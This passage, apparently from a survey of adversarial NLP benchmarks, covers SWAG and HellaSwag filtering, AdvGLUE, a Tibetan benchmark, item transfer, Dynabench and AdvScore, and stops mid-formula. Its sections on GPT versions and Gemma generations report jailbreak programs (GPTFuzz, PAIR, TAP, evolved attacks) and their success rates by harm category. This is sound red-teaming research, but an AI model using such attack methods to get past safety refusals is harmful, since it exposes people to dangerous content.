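Machine-written text has artefacts too, so a model might pick out the human-written ending without knowing anything about pianos. To prevent this, Zellers and colleagues invented adversarial filtering. A second model, the discriminator, tries to tell real endings from machine-written ones, and the software keeps the machine-written endings that it finds most convincing. The discriminator is the source model here. The procedure runs as follows:

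1. Assign nine machine-written endings to each caption.
2. Split the captions at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and train the discriminator on the larger part.
3. In the smaller part, find the easy endings, which the discriminator rates below the real one. Replace two per caption with endings from the pool that it rates as more plausible.
4. Make a new random split, train the discriminator again, and repeat until its accuracy stops falling.

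The aim is a dataset that a model cannot learn its way out of. Suppose a dataset $\mathcal D$ has $N$ items. Remove item $i$, train the model $f$ on all the others to get parameters $\theta_i^*$, and measure its error $L$ on the missing item. The dataset is adversarial for $f$ if the average error is high:

$$I(\mathcal D,f)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f_{\theta_i^*},\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big),\qquad \theta_i^*=\arg\min_\theta L\big(f_\theta,\mathcal D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)$$

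The aim is to choose endings that make a model fail as often as possible, even after it has trained on thousands of similar questions. This is a stricter condition than fooling one finished model, as TextFooler does. Nobody can search all possible choices of endings directly for the best one, so the four steps approximate it.

The SWAG discriminator combined four simple models that used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length, its word choice and how predictable its words were. Filtering reduced the discriminator's accuracy from about 60% to near chance.

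Crowdworkers then saw the real ending mixed with five of the surviving fakes. They picked the best two and marked any gibberish, which the builders removed. A question passed if the worker ranked the real ending first or second, which happened 73.7% of the time. Agreement was high on the first 1,000 questions, so only one worker checked each of the remaining 112,000. The dataset cost $23,000, or about 20 cents per question.

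The best model that Zellers and colleagues tried scored 59.2%, while five workers voting together scored 88%. The model combined ESIM, a design for natural language inference, with ELMo word representations. Zellers and colleagues noted that subtle artefacts probably remained, and that anyone could run the filter again with better models.

### BERT solves SWAG and the filter runs again

Zellers and colleagues had to rebuild their SWAG benchmark within a year, after BERT scored over 86% on it, almost as high as people. In their robustness survey, Wang and colleagues use SWAG as an example of a general risk, that a test built with a model in the loop may be tied to that model's weaknesses.

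In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how BERT had scored so well on SWAG. They removed the captions, leaving BERT only the four endings, and its accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%. When they also scrambled the words inside each ending, BERT still scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier model had scored on intact questions. BERT could not have worked out what followed from a caption it hadn't seen, so it was mostly recognising machine-written text.

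BERT had learned this from SWAG's own training data. With just 64 training questions, it beat the ELMo model trained on the full training set, but it needed over 16,000 to approach human accuracy.

Zellers and colleagues first tried to repair the test by using BERT as the discriminator and keeping SWAG's original language model to write the endings. BERT's accuracy never dropped below about 75%, because the endings were so unlike human writing that the filter could not find enough convincing ones. With endings from OpenAI's first GPT model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Rebuilding the test therefore required a stronger model to write the endings as well as a stronger discriminator.

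HellaSwag used GPT to write wrong endings and BERT to filter them, and it added text from the how-to website WikiHow. GPT was more likely to contradict itself in longer endings, which made the wrong ones easier for both people and BERT to spot. After filtering, BERT scored about 35% on one-sentence endings, 40% on two-sentence endings and 50% on three-sentence endings. Zellers and colleagues chose two sentences as a "Goldilocks zone", where people found the wrong endings absurd but BERT still often mistook them for real ones.

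One WikiHow question is about excuses for unfinished homework, and its advice is to blame technology. The real continuation is that most people, including teachers, have had problems with technology. BERT chose a nonsensical ending with plenty of technology in it, about flying at high speed on a plane and needing a traffic report.

On the video captions, the filter reduced BERT's accuracy to 25.5%, but people scored only 60% because many of the endings that fooled BERT were reasonable. Over several rounds, workers marked the realistic endings and the builders replaced them. The builders also dropped the captions on which workers agreed least. Part of the original difficulty had come from bad questions, and after these changes human accuracy on this part rose to 94%, while BERT's on the final test set was 51.7%.

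| | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM with ELMo, the best model before BERT | 59.2% | 33.3% |
| BERT-Large | 86.7% | 47.3% |
| People (majority of five) | 88% | 95.6% |

The rebuilt test was harder for every model and easier for people. BERT was still the best model tested, even though the builders had filtered the questions against it. Training on the old test, SWAG, did not help much. A BERT trained only on SWAG questions scored 34.6% on the new ones.

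These figures are good evidence that a rebuild can restore difficulty, but they don't show how much of the difficulty came from the newer source model, because the attacker model, the text and the length of the endings all changed at the same time.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of the source model. Zellers and colleagues filtered WikiHow endings against BERT-Base, then tested BERT-Large, which has three times as many parameters. It scored 63%, compared with about 41% on endings filtered against BERT-Large itself. Nobody had checked either set by hand. The larger model thus scored about 20 points higher on the test built against the smaller one, but still hadn't solved it.

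Zellers and colleagues proposed that benchmarks should "co-evolve" with the best models. When a model solves HellaSwag, someone should build another dataset in the same format using the newest generator and discriminator. They consider a task solved only when this cycle becomes impossible.

"HellaSwag: Can a Machine Really Finish Your Sentence?" estimated from existing models' scores that human-level accuracy on HellaSwag would take a billion hours of computing on a graphics card, or over 100,000 years, unless algorithms improved. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 95.3% on the benchmark in 2023.

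The cycle depends on a generator that often writes nonsense. Zellers and colleagues acknowledged this and said the future of such tests depended on progress in language generation. If the generator always wrote sensible endings, the builders would have no wrong answers, however poorly other models understood the captions. Current language models usually write sensible endings, so the builders of a third version of SWAG would have to find wrong ones some other way.

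### Altered items that must fool three models

Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE by using software to alter existing test items from five GLUE tasks: judging sentiment, spotting duplicate questions, and three forms of NLI. They applied 14 attack methods and ended up with 4,978 test items. About half have altered words, a third have altered sentences, and the rest come from human-made sources.

The word-level attacks include TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, TextBugger and SememePSO. TextBugger finds the words that matter most to a prediction and misspells them, for instance turning "foolish" into "fo01ish". SememePSO looks for replacement words in HowNet, a database of word meanings. A fifth method combines several kinds of change.

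Some sentence-level attacks rephrase a sentence with a different grammatical structure. Others add distractions, such as a random web address or the phrase "and true is true" repeated five times. The human-made items come from earlier work, including Adversarial NLI and Jia and Liang's misleading sentences.

In one item, for example, the task is to decide whether a sentence answers the question "What was the population of the Dutch Republic before this emigration?" The sentence mentions a huge influx but breaks off after saying that the population "amounted to ca." It therefore doesn't answer the question, and the source models classified it correctly.

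TextBugger inserted a space into one word, making "huge" into "hu ge", and the models changed their answer. The item then had to pass three checks:

- **Transfer.** Wang and colleagues used three source models, a BERT, a RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTas, all fine-tuned on GLUE. An item built against one of them had to fool the other two as well.
- **Closeness to the original.** At most 15% of the words could change. The new space altered one word in a sentence of sixteen. For sentence-level attacks, the builders kept the items that a software measure of meaning, BERTScore, rated closest to the originals.
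- **Human agreement.** Five crowdworkers labelled the altered item. At least four had to agree, and their label had to match the original.

To qualify, crowdworkers had to label at least 85% of 20 ordinary items correctly. The distraction items and the human-made ones did not go through any of the three checks because Wang and colleagues considered them valid by design or already verified. These items make up about 35% of the test set, so the rule that an item must fool all three models applies only to the remaining two thirds.

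The checks protect the label but don't always preserve the meaning. In one published item, the premise is that a woman flings back the left side of her coat to show a badge, and the hypothesis is that the coat covered her knees. BERT-ATTACK replaced "coat" with "sleeve" in the premise. The premise now describes a different action, in slightly odd English, but "neutral" is still the right label.

### How many of the altered items were valid

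Automatic attacks look much more powerful before anyone checks their output. On sentiment items, TextFooler changed the source models' correct answers 95.4% of the time, but the figure fell to 9.0% after all the checks.

Wang and colleagues conclude that around 90% of the generated items were invalid or ambiguous, because the attack had changed the meaning or misled the annotators too. Their own breakdown doesn't quite support this, because automatic checks removed 60–80% of the items, either for changing too many words or for failing to fool all three models. An item that fails the second check, for example by fooling BERT but not RoBERTa, may still be valid.

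Annotators disagreed with each other on 30–40% of the remaining items, and on another 20–30% the majority chose a different label, so 50–70% were rejected. That is a very high rate for a process meant to preserve the answers, and testing a model on unchecked machine-altered items would greatly understate its robustness.

The annotators agreed much more after the checks. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, rose from 0.33 to 0.67 on MNLI and from 0.11 to 0.44 on the question-and-sentence task. Wang and colleagues also report human accuracy of 85–92% on the final items, but their method almost guaranteed a score of at least 80%. They compared one random annotator with the majority of the same five people, after discarding every item on which fewer than four agreed.

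The checks also affected what the benchmark measures. People can easily understand text with typos, so TextBugger's items passed more often than those from the other word-level attacks. AdvGLUE has 933 items from TextBugger and 324 from BERT-ATTACK. A model that handles misspellings well therefore has an advantage on AdvGLUE, even if it is weak in other ways.

Wang and colleagues tested six language models fine-tuned on ordinary GLUE data. The BERT and RoBERTa in this table are new copies, separate from the source models.

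| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Typo items only | Items from Adversarial NLI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 32.0 | 13.5 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 45.1 | 26.9 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 16.6 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 67.9 | 17.1 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 67.6 | 26.9 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 74.9 | 22.8 |

ELECTRA had the highest average on GLUE, 93.16, but fell to 41.69 on AdvGLUE. It scored below RoBERTa there, even though the builders had used RoBERTa, not ELECTRA, to select the items. Training methods meant to make models robust had mixed effects. SMART, for example, raised RoBERTa's average from 50.2 to 53.7 but lowered BERT's from 33.7 to 30.3.

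Software produced most of AdvGLUE, but people wrote some of its hardest questions. The last two columns compare the two kinds of item. DeBERTa answered three quarters of the software-generated typo items correctly but fewer than a quarter of the human-written items from Adversarial NLI, where guessing would score a third. The tasks differ, so the columns are not strictly comparable, but every model did much worse on the human-written items.

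### An old model, a new model and a Tibetan benchmark

AdvGLUE was still in use in the ChatGPT era, with the same items. Cao and colleagues object that models keep improving while the tests stay the same, so a rising score may only mean that the test is out of date. Their system, HITL-GAT, presented in a December 2025 conference paper, explicitly uses the older model in testing the newer one.

The system fine-tunes the older model and the newer one on the same tasks, then runs automatic attacks against the older model. Software filters the resulting items, people check those that remain, and the newer model is tested on the final set. A new model, dataset or attack method is a reason to repeat the process.

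Cao and colleagues tried this method on Tibetan, a language with few such resources. Model A was Tibetan-BERT. For model B, they used three sizes of CINO, a multilingual model for minority languages in China. The two tasks were sorting news titles into 12 subjects and judging whether a sentence was positive or negative.

The three attacks used were all designed for Tibetan. TSAttacker swaps syllables for ones with similar numerical representations, TSTricker uses BERT-style models to find replacements that fit the context, and TSCheater swaps syllables for ones that look similar. A rough English equivalent of TSCheater's method is writing "modem" for "modern".

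One published item began as a news title in the "arts" class. The word-level version of TSCheater replaced parts of it with look-alikes until the fine-tuned Tibetan-BERT no longer classified it as arts.

The software then measured the edit distance between the two versions, which is the fewest letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. This distance could be at most a tenth of the text's length. Titles average 64 letters, so a typical one could change by up to about six.

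Next, three annotators compared the altered title with the original and scored it from 1 to 5. A 4 means someone who looks or thinks carefully for five seconds finds only a slight change, and a 5 means they find no change in appearance or no change in meaning. A title needed a 4 or 5 from all three annotators to enter the new benchmark, AdvTS. This title has a 5, so it was added, and each CINO model then classified it.

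These annotators judged how similar two texts were, while the annotators for AdvGLUE and Adversarial NLI did the more relevant task of answering the items themselves. The difference hardly matters for look-alike spellings, because a title that looks the same should have the same subject, but it could matter a great deal when a word is replaced.

AdvTS has 593 items, made up of 345 titles and 248 sentences. Nearly two thirds came from TSCheater and only 49 from TSTricker. TSTricker's word-level version changes about ten letters in an average title, so it tends to fail the edit-distance check. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how well a model handles look-alike spelling.

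The final score is the mean accuracy over the $n$ tasks:

$$\mathrm{AdvRobust}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Accuracy}_i$$

| Model | Titles, ordinary | Titles, AdvTS | Sentiment, ordinary | Sentiment, AdvTS | AdvRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINO-small | 70.2% | 49.3% | 75.5% | 62.9% | 0.5609 |
| CINO-base | 67.6% | 48.1% | 75.3% | 63.3% | 0.5572 |
| CINO-large | 70.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% | 60.9% | 0.5726 |

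The three AdvRobust scores are too close to rank the models. The best and worst differ by 1.5 points, and there are so few items that each score has a margin of error of about four points. The formula also gives equal weight to a task where guessing scores about 8% and one where it scores 50%. CINO-large has the highest average because of its results on the titles, but on sentiment it was the best of the three on ordinary sentences and the worst on altered ones.

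Cao and colleagues repeat the claim that around 90% of machine-altered texts are invalid or ambiguous, and say their own case supports it. They point out that the items surviving each attack make up, on average, 12.4% of the title test set and 8.3% of the sentiment test set. But those percentages are calculated from every text in the test set, including those where the attack failed.

TSAttacker's results allow a better estimate of how many altered texts failed the checks. The attack lowered Tibetan-BERT's accuracy by 34.2 points on 927 titles, so it must have turned about 317 right answers into wrong ones. AdvTS includes 89 of those altered titles, or 28%. For sentiment, it includes 78 of about 157 altered texts, or half. Many altered texts failed the checks, but far fewer than 90%.

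### One pass is not yet a loop

In the case study, Cao and colleagues ran the procedure once, building one benchmark from one old model and testing three new models on it. They didn't repeat it by attacking CINO, building a second benchmark from the results and testing a still newer model on both, so they have no evidence on whether the second benchmark would be harder or how soon the first would become too easy for newer models.

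Tibetan-BERT and CINO also don't really belong to different generations, since the papers on them both date from 2022. The study includes no large language model. It shows that the software works and that some items built against one Tibetan model also cause errors in another of about the same age.

Cao and colleagues attacked the CINO models directly but did not use the results for AdvTS. The strongest attack cut CINO-large's accuracy on titles from 70.4% to about 16%, compared with 53.6% on the AdvTS titles. No one had checked the texts from the direct attack, so some probably no longer fit their original labels. Still, the gap is large for a test meant to measure the new model's robustness.

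Cao and colleagues present their approach as "an early paradigm" for updating robustness benchmarks. They call Wallace and colleagues' two-round Quizbowl project an "embryo" of the idea and list Adversarial NLI among the benchmarks that never evolve.

This is unfair to the earlier work. Adversarial NLI went through three rounds, and Dynabench was built to add more. In 2019, after rebuilding their own benchmark SWAG as HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues proposed benchmarks that evolve with models. Cao and colleagues cite neither Dynabench nor HellaSwag.

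They can reasonably make a narrower claim. Wallace et al. and Nie et al. needed people to write every item, which is expensive, and enough Tibetan writers would be hard to find. Wang et al. automated the drafting but built AdvGLUE only once. HITL-GAT combines automatic drafting and repeated renewal in a single tool, and AdvTS is the first benchmark of its kind for Tibetan.

For evidence that a machine-drafted test can be renewed, HellaSwag is the better case, because its builders actually went round a second time.

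## What items built against one model show about another

Builders renew a benchmark to test new models, but every item in it comes from an attack on an older model. The items are useful only if they transfer, meaning that items built against one model also make another fail.

If a new model fails an item built against an older one, and the answer key is right, the new model has a weakness too. A correct answer is harder to interpret, because the new model may be more robust, or the item may have exploited a peculiarity of the old model that the new one never had.

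### Why old items overstate robustness

Suppose each of 100 questions can be reworded in ten ways without changing the answer, and a new model fails exactly one rewording of each question. An attacker who can query the model can try all ten and find the one it fails, so its accuracy under a fresh attack is zero. If the model is instead tested on the rewordings that an older model failed, and the two models' weaknesses are unrelated, it scores about 90%.

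In general, let $A(x)$ be the set of alterations of a text $x$ that preserve its answer $y$. An ideal fresh attack on model $f$ leaves it with accuracy

$$\mathrm{Fresh}(f)=\mathbb E\Big[\min_{x'\in A(x)}\mathbf 1[f(x')=y]\Big]$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A benchmark built against source model $g$ contains only one alteration of each text, $x'_g$, so the new model's score is

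$$\mathrm{Transfer}(f)=\mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1[f(x'_g)=y]\big]\;\geq\;\mathrm{Fresh}(f)$$

The inequality holds because $x'_g$ is one member of $A(x)$, and the fresh attack picks the worst member. Real attacks don't search every alteration, so a weak attack could be less effective than the old items. But an attacker with access to the new model can always try the old items first and then keep searching.

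The gap can be large, as it was for CINO-large on the Tibetan news titles.

### Successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Over Time*, asked whether new versions of a language model resist attacks better than old ones. They later extended the study, which now covers 33 versions of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and ran three kinds of test:

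- Classification, using five GLUE tasks. They altered the instructions, the questions or the worked examples in the prompt. The altered questions came from AdvGLUE, and the altered instructions came from attacks on smaller models such as T5.
- A choice between a correct answer and a false one that another model, Mistral-7B, had written.
- Jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer a request it should refuse.

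Only the classification test clearly measures transfer. The second test uses the false answers that differed most from the correct ones, selected without checking whether any model mistook them for correct. The jailbreak programs revise their attempts using the target model's replies, so running them is closer to a fresh attack than to a test of transfer.

For classification, Liu and colleagues report the relative loss of accuracy:

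$$\mathrm{PDR}=\frac{\text{accuracy on ordinary inputs}-\text{accuracy on adversarial inputs}}{\text{accuracy on ordinary inputs}}$$

When the prompt contained no worked examples, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had the largest loss of the three GPT-3.5 versions in 14 of 15 comparisons. But it scored only 18.9% on ordinary film-review sentences, where guessing would score about 50% and the previous version had scored 87.4%. Liu and colleagues found that it often ignored the required answer format, which is a real fault but weak evidence about its robustness.

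Some of the other numbers look suspicious too. With worked examples in the prompt, all three versions of GPT-3.5 and all four versions of GPT-4 lost exactly 19.7% of their accuracy on AdvGLUE's version of RTE, an NLI task. The losses would hardly be identical unless all seven models were giving nearly every item the same label. In that case, the loss only reflects a different mix of correct labels in the original test set and AdvGLUE's version.

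Some of the attacks that AdvGLUE selected in 2021 to fool BERT and RoBERTa also work on GPT-4o, a much larger model. On the sentiment items, without worked examples, GPT-4o's May, August and November 2024 versions lost 29.7%, 28.8% and 31.8% of their accuracy. On the duplicate-question task, they lost only 2–4%. Neither later version clearly improved on the one before.

The jailbreak results change more between versions. The table gives the share of attempts each GPT version refused, as judged by GPT-4, under three published attack programs.

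| Version | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 14.4% | 25.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 56.2% | 36.3% | 38.7% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 25.0% | 23.1% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 20.6% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 33.8% | 55.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 53.7% | 68.1% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 13.7% | 63.4% | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 21.9% | 10.6% | 21.3% |
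| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 45.6% | 21.9% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 55.0% | 22.5% | 35.0% |

GPT-4o improved with each version against all three programs, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improved and then got worse. The first GPT-4o refused far fewer PAIR and TAP attempts than the GPT-4 version released a month earlier.

The GPT-3.5 version that was worst at classification was also the best at refusing jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues suspected a trade-off and tested for it by fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on about 20,000 safety examples. The model's refusal rate against PAIR rose from 16.9% to 86.3%, while its score on the sentiment test fell from 83.8% to 52.2%, close to chance. So safety training can damage other abilities, but a test on one small model with one training set doesn't establish that it did so in OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

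They also repeated the classification tests every week from January 2024. The scores for "GPT-3.5" suddenly changed in mid-February, when OpenAI redirected that name to a newer version. Anyone comparing scores over time therefore has to record the exact version tested.

Liu and colleagues conclude that model updates do not consistently improve robustness. The jailbreak table supports this well, but the classification results are weaker evidence because they do not separate robustness from the ability to answer in the right format.

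### Attacks replayed across four generations of Gemma

Measuring transfer properly requires attacking every model directly and then replaying each model's attacks on the others. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) did this with four generations of Google's Gemma models, released between 2024 and 2026.

A search program started from 400 harmful requests and evolved attacks against one model at a time, keeping the best attack in each of up to 288 categories. Mitra ran the search three times per model with different random seeds, then tested each run's saved attacks on the other three models. An attack counted as successful if a judge, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, labelled the response harmful and not a refusal.

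| Tested model | Attacks evolved on this model | Attacks evolved on other generations | Original requests, no evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 21.3% | 4.7–7.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 19.0% | at most 7.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 33.7% | 4.5–6.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 12.3% | 1.4–2.8% | 4.6% |

Attacks evolved on older models succeeded 1.4–2.8% of the time when replayed on Gemma 4 (forward transfer). Attacks evolved on newer models succeeded 4.7–7.9% of the time when replayed on Gemma 1 (backward transfer). Across all pairs of models, replayed attacks succeeded 1.4–7.9% of the time, compared with 12.3–33.7% for attacks evolved on the tested model.

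A safety team that tested Gemma 4 with attacks saved from Gemma 3 would have seen 2.4% of them succeed. A fresh search against Gemma 4 succeeded five times as often.

Replayed attacks can also give the wrong safety ranking. Gemma 3 looks about as safe as Gemma 1 under replayed attacks, but it is the weakest of the four models under fresh attack. A fixed test made from other generations' attacks would not have shown that safety got worse between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, which Mitra considers the study's most surprising finding.

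The last column shows that the replayed attacks succeeded less often than the original requests on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, and about as often on Gemma 1. The comparison is rough because the evolved collections cover a different mix of topics from the original requests, but it suggests that most of what the search found applied only to the model it was attacking.

The models' weaknesses also changed between generations. Cybercrime attacks succeeded 70% of the time on Gemma 1, 83% on Gemma 3 and 2% on Gemma 4. Misinformation attacks succeeded 7% of the time on Gemma 1, 80% on Gemma 3 and 53% on Gemma 4. A test based on Gemma 1's failures would have concentrated on cybercrime, which Gemma 4 handles well, and almost ignored misinformation, Gemma 4's greatest weakness.

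With only three runs per model, no comparison between two models can reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. There are $\binom{6}{3}=20$ ways to divide six results into two groups of three. Even if every run on one model beats every run on the other, a two-sided test counts both that split and its mirror image, so the lowest possible p-value is $2/20=0.10$. Every Gemma 3 run exceeded every Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 run, so the direction is at least consistent. The generations also differ in size, and the last two can process images, so age is not the only difference.

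The results also depend heavily on the judge. A larger model reviewed 46 responses that the judge had labeled harmful and agreed on 34. The first version of the paper counted every non-refusal as a success, which gave transfer rates of 44–46% into Gemma 3 and 14–18% into Gemma 4. Most of these non-refusals were harmless, so the earlier rates overstated transfer by a factor of 6 to 16.

Evolved jailbreaks transfer poorly between models, but some other adversarial items transfer better. Adversarial NLI, for example, still causes errors in models from 2026. People who write such items often use negation, numbers or missing context, which can be difficult for many models. An automatic search is more likely to find something that works on only one model.

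### The penalty for being the source model

When items do transfer, they may still transfer unequally. Take three models, A, A′ and B, which each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. A and A′ are relatives and miss 100 of the same questions. A and B are unrelated and share only 40 errors, as chance would predict. Now keep only the 200 questions that A misses:

| Model | All 1,000 questions | The 200 questions A misses |
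|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% |
| A′ | 80% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 80% |

The models are equally accurate on the full test, but their scores differ by 80 points on the filtered one. The filtered test is hard for A and its relative, but it isn't a fair way to rank the models.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect with 18 language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each model in turn as the source model and tested all 18 on every resulting set. The items came from four ordinary datasets, two for NLI (MNLI and SNLI) and two for multiple-choice common sense (Cosmos QA and SocialIQA).

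To select the hard items, they adapted a filter called AFLite:

1. Fine-tune the source model on a small part of the training data, then use it to turn every item into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on those numbers, each on a different random part of the training set.
3. For each test item $i$, calculate the share of the classifiers' predictions that are correct:

$$\tilde p(i)=\frac{\text{number of correct predictions for item } i}{\text{number of predictions for item } i}$$

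4. Remove the items whose share reaches a set threshold, and repeat until few easy training items are left to remove.

The filter never trains on the test items. Phang and colleagues also fine-tuned the tested models separately from the copies used for filtering, and averaged each model's results over three runs.

Filtering with a stronger source model made the test harder for nearly every model. Most models scored 80–90% on the full MNLI test set, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with the strongest source model, a large DeBERTa. Guessing would score about 33%.

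The rankings changed with the source model, especially on the two NLI datasets. No model rose when the filter used that model's own pretrained version, and almost every model fell several places, except the weakest, which were already at the bottom.

Bias toward particular models explains only part of this instability. On the most strongly filtered NLI sets, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%, so neighbouring models were an average of 0.6 points apart. If 500 items remained, a score of 40% would have a standard error of 2.2 points, and chance alone could reorder many models. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this explanation. But chance would sometimes move a model up on the test filtered with its own pretrained version, and no model moved up on that test.

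Their filter also tended to keep items that people disagreed on. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI item, and they agreed less on the items left after filtering when the source model was stronger. Such items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the filter cannot distinguish between these cases. An accuracy score counts the majority's label as correct for every item.

The evidence on human-written items is thinner. Phang and colleagues tested the same models on Adversarial NLI and on the questions from *Beat the AI*. Both were harder for all models, and RoBERTa scored clearly below chance on the two Adversarial NLI rounds written against it, while most other models scored near chance. This looks like the same penalty, but only two of the 18 models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, were source models for these datasets, and neither was among the strongest in the study. Phang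 and colleagues therefore drew no firm conclusion about human-written tests. They also tested no model larger than 1.5 billion parameters, so the size of the penalty for today's models is unknown.

They recommend testing a wide range of models and never using the source model's own score to show how hard a benchmark is.

### Dynabench's replies

Kiela and colleagues anticipated several of these objections when they introduced Dynabench, and they conceded some of them.

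One proposal to keep a test from depending too much on one source model is to use several models with different designs, each trained from several random starting points. This makes the test fairer among the source models, but a new model with different weaknesses still has an advantage. If builders keep only the questions that both model A and model B miss, A and B each score zero, while an unrelated third model of the same ability still scores about 80%. Phang and colleagues add that mixing source models would not solve the problem of disputed labels, since selecting questions with any of the source models they tried favoured such items.

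Kiela and colleagues also admit that nobody can include future models. They argue that a varied group of current models is a reasonable substitute if those models are already good at the task, but they offer no guarantee. The Gemma results cast doubt on this, at least for automatic attacks, because even attacks built against one model rarely worked on its immediate successor.

Another risk is that writers concentrate on the latest model's weakness while an earlier weakness returns in the next model. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that adversarial writing may give too much weight to rare events and to a few properties of the source model. Kiela and colleagues suggest addressing this by testing each model on every past round, plus any good static tests, perhaps with less weight on older rounds. They compare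 this to software testing, where engineers keep the old tests when they write new ones.

This is sensible, but the combined score then depends on the weights. The final RoBERTa in the Adversarial NLI project scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three rounds. Its plain average is 55.7%. If each round counts half as much as the next, the average drops to

$$\frac{0.25\times73.8+0.5\times48.9+1\times44.4}{1.75}=49.9\%$$

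Kiela and colleagues do not propose a specific discount, so a dynamic benchmark should publish each round's scores as well as any average.

### Comparing one edition with the next

If a benchmark changes every year, a score of 60% this year may reflect better or worse performance than 60% last year. Kiela and colleagues accept this and point out that machine translation researchers already do too, since nobody directly compares a score on the 2014 edition of the field's annual competition with one on the 2016 edition.

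Two unchanged models can switch rank between editions if the mix of easy and hard items changes. Suppose model A answers 95% of easy items and 30% of hard ones correctly, and model B answers 85% and 50%. If 80% of the first edition's items are easy, A scores 82% and B scores 78%. If only 20% of the second edition's items are easy, A scores 43% and B scores 57%.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, give a limit on how far this effect can go. They place every item on a difficulty scale $z$ from 0 to 1. If $s_f(z)$ is model $f$'s expected score at difficulty $z$, its benchmark score is the average over the $n$ items:

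$$S(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_f(z_i)$$

Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the gap between the same two models under two different mixes of difficulty, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$. Then

$$|D_1-D_2|\leq L\cdot W_1(\nu_1,\nu_2)$$

Here $L$ is the fastest rate at which the gap between the models changes with difficulty. $W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance the items must move along the scale to turn one mix into the other.

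If the easy items in the example are at 0.2 and the hard ones at 0.8, B's lead over A rises from −10 points on the easy items to +20 on the hard ones over a distance of 0.6. If it rises steadily, $L=0.30/0.6=0.5$. Turning the first edition into the second means moving 60% of the items by 0.6, so $W_1=0.36$. The bound is therefore $0.5\times0.36=0.18$, or 18 points, which is exactly how much B's lead changes, from −4 to +14. If A had led by more than 18 points in the first edition, it would have kept its lead in the second.

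Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulty for 25 popular benchmarks and compared each benchmark's mix of difficulties with an even spread across the scale. In 10 of them, items would have to move by at least a tenth of the scale on average to produce an even spread. These 10 are not necessarily bad, because the paper treats an even spread only as a neutral default for when nobody knows which difficulties matter most. But two tests whose mixes differ this much can easily rank the same models differently.

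Their method assumes that all models find roughly the same items hard. That assumption is less likely to hold under adversarial selection, which picks items that are especially hard for one model. In experiments by Phang and colleagues, the weakest models did slightly better on some datasets when a stronger source model was used for filtering. Matching the difficulty of two editions would make them easier to compare but would not remove the penalty for the source model.

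A more direct solution is to run the old models on the new edition. Kiela and colleagues wanted Dynabench to host models so that it could do this automatically. This tests all the models on the same items, but it works only while the old models remain available.

### Measuring whether an item is still adversarial

As models improve, an adversarial item may become easy for them as well as for people. It may also turn out to have been ambiguous all along. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvScore, a measure designed to track these changes using answers from both people and models.

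AdvScore uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and questions' difficulty together. For respondent $i$, human or machine, and question $j$, the probability of a correct answer is

$$p_{ij}=\sigma\big(\gamma_j(\beta_i-\theta_j)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac1{1+e^{-t}}$$

where $\beta_i$ is the respondent's skill and $\theta_j$ is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. The discriminability $\gamma_j$ says how strongly the answer depends on skill. If it is near zero, experts and beginners do about equally well, which often means that the question is flawed.

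The calculation then has four steps:

1. Take the people with above-average skill for people, and the models with above-average skill for models. Call the average skill of each group $\beta_H$ and $\beta_M$.
2. Calculate the margin, which is how much likelier the skilled people are to answer correctly:

$$\mu_j=\sigma\big(\gamma_j(\beta_H-\theta_j)\big)-\sigma\big(\gamma_j(\beta_M-\theta_j)\big)$$

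3. Estimate disagreement among experts, $\delta_j$. Experts here are people at least one standard deviation above the average, and $\delta_j$ is the mean deviation of their predicted probabilities of success.
4. Calculate how informative the question is about skill, $\kappa_j$. The original formula contains an integral, but for positive $\gamma_j$ it simplifies to $\kappa_j=1-e^{-\gamma_j}$.

The score of a question is

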